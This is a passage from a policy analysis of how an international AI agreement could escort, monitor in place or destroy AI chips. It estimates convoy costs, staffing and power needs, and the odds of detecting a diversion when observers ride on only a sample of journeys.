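Suppose a gang learns the three-day window and the four approved routes. If it can ambush only one road on one day, it has a one in 12 chance of choosing correctly. But all four routes start at the same gate, so the gang could watch the gate for three days and follow the lorry. Late release protects better against an ambush far along the road than against pursuit. It also does little against a corrupt driver, who must learn the route eventually.

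The host state could abuse late release by bringing the departure forward and leaving the observers behind. To prevent this, the observers should reach the site before the departure window opens, and the convoy should not leave without them. The observers might then wait three days for a one-day journey, which is a good reason to keep the window short.

The draft's emergency exception is a larger loophole. It lets a party move chips for safety or security reasons and notify the inspection body as soon as practicable. A leaked route might count as a security reason, so a government could leak its own route and rush the chips out unobserved. If a route leaks, postponing the convoy would usually be better, because the chips are safer in the building. A fire or flood would be a better reason to move them early.

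Approval could also cause delays, since the United States and China can each veto the inspection body's decisions. In another article, Scher and colleagues give transfers between and within member countries a presumption of approval. The agreement could make this practical by treating a transfer as approved after ten days unless someone raised a specific objection. That would leave four days to assign the observers.

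### When to leave chips in place or destroy them

Chips don't need an escort if inspectors monitor them where they are, which Scher and Thiergart think could begin immediately. Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters that had to move could keep using their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, which would be enough to run an existing model for users but not to join efficiently in a training run spread over many sites. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the owner's code. They would still have to check what the chips were doing, because the group could train a model on its own. By the earlier best-case estimate, 128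 H100s could reach the draft's training limit in about three months.

The choice between moving chips and monitoring them where they are depends partly on inspectors' time. Keeping one inspector at a site around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts and leave. Moving 200 chips might occupy four observers for a week, including the packing, so the move would save time almost immediately. If two inspectors instead visited for one day a week and relied on cameras in between, the move would start to save time after about 14 weeks. Both estimates assume that the destination already has enough inspectors.

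Moving 10,000 chips, by contrast, would take about 16 trailers and a destination with enough spare power and cooling, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge someone might first have to build. Monitoring a larger site in place would probably not require proportionally more inspectors. Monitoring in place is therefore better for large sites, and for smaller ones if the roads are dangerous or remote monitoring will be ready within a few months. Chips waiting to move could stay switched off, under seals and cameras.

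Destroying chips on site is worth considering when they are old or broken, or when a state is leaving the agreement, since it avoids a convoy through a country that may no longer cooperate. Under the INF Treaty, each side had 90 days to move its deployed shorter-range missiles to elimination sites, so even destroying them involved transport. For chips, a mobile shredder like those used for old hard drives could probably go to the servers instead.

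Owners of newer chips would have good reason to object, since nobody could restore destroyed chips if the agreement later allowed more uses for them. Governments would probably have to pay compensation. Inspectors would also have to test the chips before destroying them, or a government could shred dummies and keep the real ones.

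## How many journeys consolidation would need, and what escorts would cost

Host-state guards with foreign observers may be the best escort for a large load of chips, but an agreement would need enough of them. The number needed depends more on how many sites the chips come from than on how many chips there are. Collecting one million chips from 10,000 small sites in 120 days would take roughly 3,700 people and cost about $1 billion, or 3 percent of the chips' value. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has run such an operation and several inputs, including the size of a trailer load and the daily price of an escort, are assumptions.

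### The world's chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Their combined computing power was about 20 million H100-equivalents. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, perhaps 16 million of those H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year, assuming a three-month lag between sale and use.

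Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owns about a quarter. Many of these companies' chips are in very large data centres, which the draft agreement would usually leave in place.

The chips are also concentrated in one country. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the total, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips are probably more scattered than Google's, so they may account for a large share of China's pickups.

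The totals will soon be out of date. Epoch reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate 20 million H100-equivalents would grow to about 50 million by the end of 2026. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world is on pace for about 200 million chips by the end of 2028. The number of small sites may grow more slowly, since the five big American companies' share of the total rose from 63 to 71 percent in less than two years.

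### How many small clusters

The draft agreement clearly requires clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents to move, down to its limit of 16, but nobody has counted these clusters. Scher and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution to data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In this distribution, the number of clusters above a given size falls by the same percentage each time that size doubles.

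A small change in that percentage makes a big difference. The table applies three illustrative values to 20 million H100-equivalents, assuming that every chip is in a cluster of at least 16 and that the largest cluster has one million.

| Fall in number of clusters at each doubling of size | Chips in clusters of 16 to 1,000 | Number of these clusters | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 550,000 | 4,400 | 127 |
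| 34% | 1.0 million | 9,300 | 111 |
| 38% | 1.9 million | 19,100 | 97 |

The average size hardly changes, but the number of clusters more than quadruples. We can't tell from the supercomputer data which row is closest to the truth, because a curve fitted to supercomputers is weak evidence about clusters as small as a laboratory's three servers. A better estimate would need sales records, which the draft would have governments collect anyway.

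The middle row is close to the round numbers used below, which are one million H100-equivalents (5 percent of the 2025 stock) in 10,000 clusters averaging 100 each.

### Trailers and pickups

One million H100s would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers. At 80 servers to a trailer, that is about 1,560 trailer loads, or 13 a day over 120 days. Eighty is a plausible load. If a server packed for shipping weighs around 170 kilograms, 80 weigh under 14 tonnes, which a full-size trailer can carry easily. Floor space would probably be the tighter limit.

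But an average cluster has only 12 or 13 servers, which would fill less than a sixth of a trailer that holds 80. Sending a separate team to collect each cluster would require 10,000 pickups, or 83 a day over 120 days and 14 a day over two years. The number of teams needed therefore depends on the number of stops, and hardly at all on the weight of the servers.

Newer equipment makes the loads lighter still. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one Google TPUv7 chip as about 2.3 H100s, so a million H100-equivalents would be about 435,000 TPUv7s. That would mean fewer trailers but not necessarily fewer stops, since a university would still need a visit if it had one rack of new chips instead of three racks of old ones.

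### What a team costs

The cost of escorting can be written as:

**Cost = journeys × days per journey × daily cost of a team and its vehicles + training + control centres + reserve**

Escorting chips under a treaty has no market price, so the daily cost has to be estimated from similar work. For armed officers, a reasonable comparison is the US Marshals Service, a federal police force that guards courts and moves prisoners. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the service has 3,892 deputy marshals and a 2026 budget of $1.732 billion for salaries and expenses. That is about $445,000 per deputy, including support staff and other overhead. If a deputy works 220 days a year, each working day costs about $2,000.

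The base case uses these assumptions:

- **Team.** Eight people: two drivers, four guards in a separate vehicle, and two observers from different governments. Each costs $2,000 a day, including the observers' travel. The vehicles cost another $2,000, so the team costs $18,000 a day.
- **Time.** Four days per pickup. The team spends one day identifying and testing the chips, one packing and loading, one driving about 300 miles to the monitored site, and one returning.
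- **Training.** Two weeks for people who are already police officers, soldiers or technicians, at $20,000 each.
- **Control centres.** $50 million a year or part of a year, slightly less than the US Office of Secure Transportation (OST) spends annually on communications and buildings.
- **Reserve.** An extra 20 percent of the travelling cost for breakdowns, bad weather and repeat visits.

The travelling cost is then 10,000 × 4 × $18,000, or $720 million. The work takes 320,000 person-days. Someone who works five days in seven can work about 86 days in a 120-day period, so the operation needs about 3,700 people, and training them costs $75 million. With $50 million for control centres and $144 million in reserve, the total is about $990 million.

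This covers escorts, drivers and vehicles, but not insurance, the technicians who take the racks apart, or the work of reinstalling the servers.

### What changes the total

The table varies one assumption at a time. Its last two rows add full trailer loads to the base case but keep the same team and four days.

| Case | Journeys | Journeys a day | People | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, 120 days | 10,000 | 83 | 3,700 | $990 million |
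| Two years instead of 120 days | 10,000 | 14 | 730 | $980 million |
| Start on day 31, once observers have visas | 10,000 | 111 | 5,000 | $1.0 billion |
| Half as many chips | 5,000 | 42 | 1,900 | $520 million |
| Clusters average 200 chips | 5,000 | 42 | 1,900 | $520 million |
| Clusters average 50 chips | 20,000 | 167 | 7,500 | $1.9 billion |
| Teams of four, with one van | 10,000 | 83 | 1,900 | $520 million |
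| Clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 also move | 13,000 | 108 | 4,800 | $1.3 billion |
| All large data centres move too | 39,700 | 331 | 14,800 | $3.8 billion |

The deadline has almost no effect on the cost. Each pickup takes the same amount of work whenever it happens, and the cost of running the control centres for a second year roughly cancels out the savings on training. But a short deadline requires five times as many people. The costs are similar only if governments can borrow staff for four months and then send them back. If they had to hire 3,700 people permanently, the 120-day version would be much more expensive.

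The second-to-last row matters because the draft is unclear about clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. On the middle curve above, these clusters hold about 1.9 million in total, at some 640 sites. Moving them would nearly triple the number of chips transported but raise the total cost by less than a third, because each trailer would be full. Travel costs $720 a chip when a team collects 100 chips, and about $113 a chip when it collects 640 chips.

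The last row is more of a thought experiment. Escorting the contents of every large data centre would cost around 0.6 percent of their value, so the obstacle would be finding sites that could power 19 million H100-equivalents rather than the price.

### How that compares with OST and with the cargo

The base case would cost a little more than twice OST's 2026 budget of $449 million. It would need about seven times as many people as OST's 502 posts, and OST has been recruiting and training for half a century. At 300 miles a journey, the loaded vehicles would cover three million miles in four months, more than the roughly 2.8 million OST has averaged in a year.

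Dividing OST's whole budget by its number of posts and by 220 working days gives another estimate of the day rate, about $4,100 per person, which is twice the figure for the Marshals. At that rate the base case would cost $1.3 billion before any reserve, instead of $845 million. OST's figure is probably too high for chips, because it includes the cost of developing a trailer that can protect a nuclear weapon in a crash. But a new organisation set up in a hurry is likely to cost more than an established one.

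At Scher and colleagues' mid-2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, one million H100s are worth $31 billion. Escorts would cost about 3 percent of that, which seems affordable for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe.

A larger guard team is harder to justify for small loads. The average pickup is worth $3.1 million, and using a team of eight instead of four costs an extra $36,000. On price alone, the larger team pays for itself only if it prevents a theft on at least one journey in 87. Theft is a serious problem for this kind of freight, but nothing suggests it is nearly that common. For a full trailer worth $20 million, the break-even point is one theft in about 560 journeys, which is more plausible on a dangerous route.

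A theft would risk more than the price of the chips, because whoever bought them could use them to train a banned model. But Scher and colleagues estimate that 100 H100s would need about 117 days to reach the draft's training limit, which leaves time to search for them. Two drivers and two observers are probably enough for most small pickups.

### Regional collection points

The small teams could also take the servers a short distance to a guarded warehouse, where workers would combine several loads into a full trailer. The trailer would then travel to the monitored data centre with a full escort.

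Suppose there are 50 of these collection points. Each pickup now occupies a team of four for three days, and all the pickups together cost $270 million. Each of the 1,560 trailer journeys occupies a team of eight for three days, and together they cost $84 million. Guarding the warehouses adds $144 million if each has two guards and two observers on duty around the clock for 120 days. The table compares these costs with those of direct journeys, and leaves out training, control centres and reserves.

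| Design | Monitored site 300 miles away | Monitored site 1,500 miles away |
|---|---|---|
| Team of eight, direct | $720 million | $1.44 billion |
| Team of four, direct | $360 million | $720 million |
| Collection points, then full trailers | $500 million | $610 million |

The longer distance assumes three days' driving in each direction. Collection points are worth having only when the monitored sites are far away, because one trailer then replaces about six vans on the long part of the trip. In a small country, or a large one with monitored sites in every region, driving the chips straight to a monitored site would be simpler.

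Collection points also have security drawbacks that aren't in the table. The servers change hands an extra time, which gives insiders another chance to swap or remove them. Each collection point would send out a trailer about every four days, so it would often hold several hundred chips. That would make it a covered chip cluster under the draft, and inspectors would have to treat it as a declared facility from the first day.

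A cheaper compromise is for one lorry to make several stops. Six average clusters would nearly fill its trailer, and the team would make the long drive once instead of six times. But a lorry that leaves the first site with 100 chips might leave the sixth with 600, so the whole route would need the protection suited to its last stage.

### Rail

A train spreads the cost of its guards over more cargo than a lorry can carry. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Atlas Railcar* (2025) describes a design for moving used nuclear fuel in which one escort car, with armed guards and monitoring equipment, protects one to seven cargo cars. The Atlas railcar took ten years of development and testing to meet the industry's standard for highly radioactive cargo. Chips could travel in ordinary freight wagons and would not need the buffer cars that keep people away from the radiation.

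If each wagon held as much as three trailers, a seven-wagon train would carry about 13,400 chips, and 75 trains could move all one million. The United States paid about $500,000 for each Russian warhead train in 2000. At that price, 75 trains would cost $37 million, not counting inflation or the guards' pay, while the trailer journeys from the collection points would cost $84 million over 300 miles and $197 million over 1,500. Rail would therefore save some money on long routes, but the 10,000 pickups, which are the most expensive part, would still be needed.

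Escorting chips by train makes more sense for emptying a large data centre that inspectors can't monitor in place. One train could carry 13,400 chips in a single journey, with one group of observers. The danger is that all the chips would be together if someone took them. In the best case for whoever did, that many H100s would reach the draft's training limit in less than a day. A host state that diverted the train would need time to set the chips up, but after that there would be almost no time to respond.

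### Observing only some of the journeys

Foreign observers are likely to be scarce, so an inspection body might put them on a random sample of journeys. This can work well against a large diversion. Suppose observers join 20 percent of the trailers and a government wants to divert 10,000 chips, which takes 16 full trailers. The chance that none of the 16 has an observer is 0.8^16, or about 3 percent.

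A government that wants fewer chips has much better odds.

| Chips diverted | Trailers needed | Chance that no observer is on any of them: 10% observed | 20% observed | 50% observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 1,920 | 3 | 73% | 51% | 13% |
| 3,200 | 5 | 59% | 33% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 16 | 19% | 3% | Less than 0.01% |

The chips in one trailer could complete a banned training run in about 18 days, so an 80 percent chance of getting away with diverting a trailer is concerning. Sampling would suit an agreement that could tolerate losing a few hundred chips but not ten thousand.

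Even the 3 percent depends on several assumptions that a determined government could break.

**The choice of which trailers carry observers has to stay secret.** The calculation assumes that the government picks the 16 trailers it will divert before it knows which ones have observers. If it can see who is in the cab, it will divert only unobserved trailers, and the chance of being caught falls to zero however many it diverts. Opening randomly chosen crates on arrival avoids this problem, because a government that has packed dummy servers can't swap the real ones back in once the crates are sealed.

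**The draw has to select each journey separately.** An inspection body might find it convenient to observe every journey on one day in five, but a government could then send all 16 trailers on the same day and have an 80 percent chance that none would be observed. It could get a similar result if observers covered only some regions.

If an observer detects a diversion only 70 percent of the time, rather than every time, the chance that all 16 trailers get through undetected rises from 3 to 9 percent.

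**Loads have to stay the same size.** Suppose a trailer can carry 12 of the 72-chip racks that Nvidia now sells, and each chip counts as two H100s. Each trailer then holds 1,728 H100-equivalents. Moving 10,000 H100-equivalents would take only six trailers, and the chance of escaping would be 26 percent.

Sampling also saves only 18 percent of the travelling cost, or $128 million in the base case, if the two observers are left off four journeys in five. They account for $4,000 of the $18,000 a day that a full team costs. With teams of four, the saving is the same amount, but it is about a third of the cost.

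Almost all the savings are in the small pickups. If the chips went through collection points, two observers on every full trailer would cost about $19 million for all 1,560 journeys. It would be foolish to leave some trailers unobserved to save part of that, because each is worth $20 million. A better plan is to observe every full trailer and only a sample of the vans, and to count the chips at both ends of every journey. The counts would still show if chips were missing from an unobserved van, but not who took them.

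### Whether people or power would run out first

In a 120-day consolidation, foreign observers would probably run short first. Guards are easier to find because large countries already have many thousands of armed police officers and soldiers who could learn the job in a couple of weeks. Observers are harder to find because they also have to know what the inside of a server should look like and get visas from a government that may not want them there.

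Sending two observers on each of 10,000 four-day pickups would require 80,000 observer-days. Finishing in 120 days would take about 930 observers, and finishing in two years would take about 180. If the small clusters are distributed like the rest of the world's computing power, the United States would have to admit about 670 observers for the 120-day version. START let each side list up to 400 inspectors.

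The burden would also be uneven, because the United States would have roughly seven pickups for every one in China. If each government put one observer on every journey in the other's country, China would need to send about 340 people and the United States fewer than 50. Sampling the small pickups would help more with staffing than with cost. Observing a fifth of them would reduce the total from 930 observers to about 190.

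Over two years, electricity at the receiving sites looks like the tighter limit. An H100 uses 700 watts, and Epoch AI notes that a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so one million H100s would need about 1.4 gigawatts. Newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and reports that they used 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 gigawatts per million.

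OpenAI's capacity grew by 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, so finding this much power is possible within two years, but it would be very hard within 120 days unless the agreement freed some. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025. If a ban on large training runs left some of the chips used for that work idle, the data centres could switch them off and use their electricity and cooling for the incoming chips, although they would still need space for the extra racks.

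Storage is much less of a problem than power. Packed three to a pallet, 125,000 servers would cover about 50,000 square metres in a single layer, or perhaps 100,000 with room to move between them. A few large warehouses could hold them. Scher and colleagues recommend preparing receiving sites and training staff before the agreement takes effect. They would also require every covered cluster to be accessible, for example within 12 hours of an international airport, and plenty of warehouses would meet that condition.

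But leaving the chips idle in a warehouse would be expensive. If $31 billion of H100s lose their value evenly over four years, they lose about $21 million a day. Keeping them all off for 46 days would cost as much as the whole escort operation, and 120 days would cost $2.6 billion. Their owners would want compensation, and some would have a strong reason to hide their chips instead of declaring them.

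The convoys should therefore leave only when the destination has power for the servers, even if teams are ready earlier. Until then, the chips could wait at their original site under seals and cameras. This works for a university with a few dozen servers in one locked room. It would be harder at thousands of sites at once, because the cameras and the visits to check them would occupy some of the inspectors needed for the convoys.
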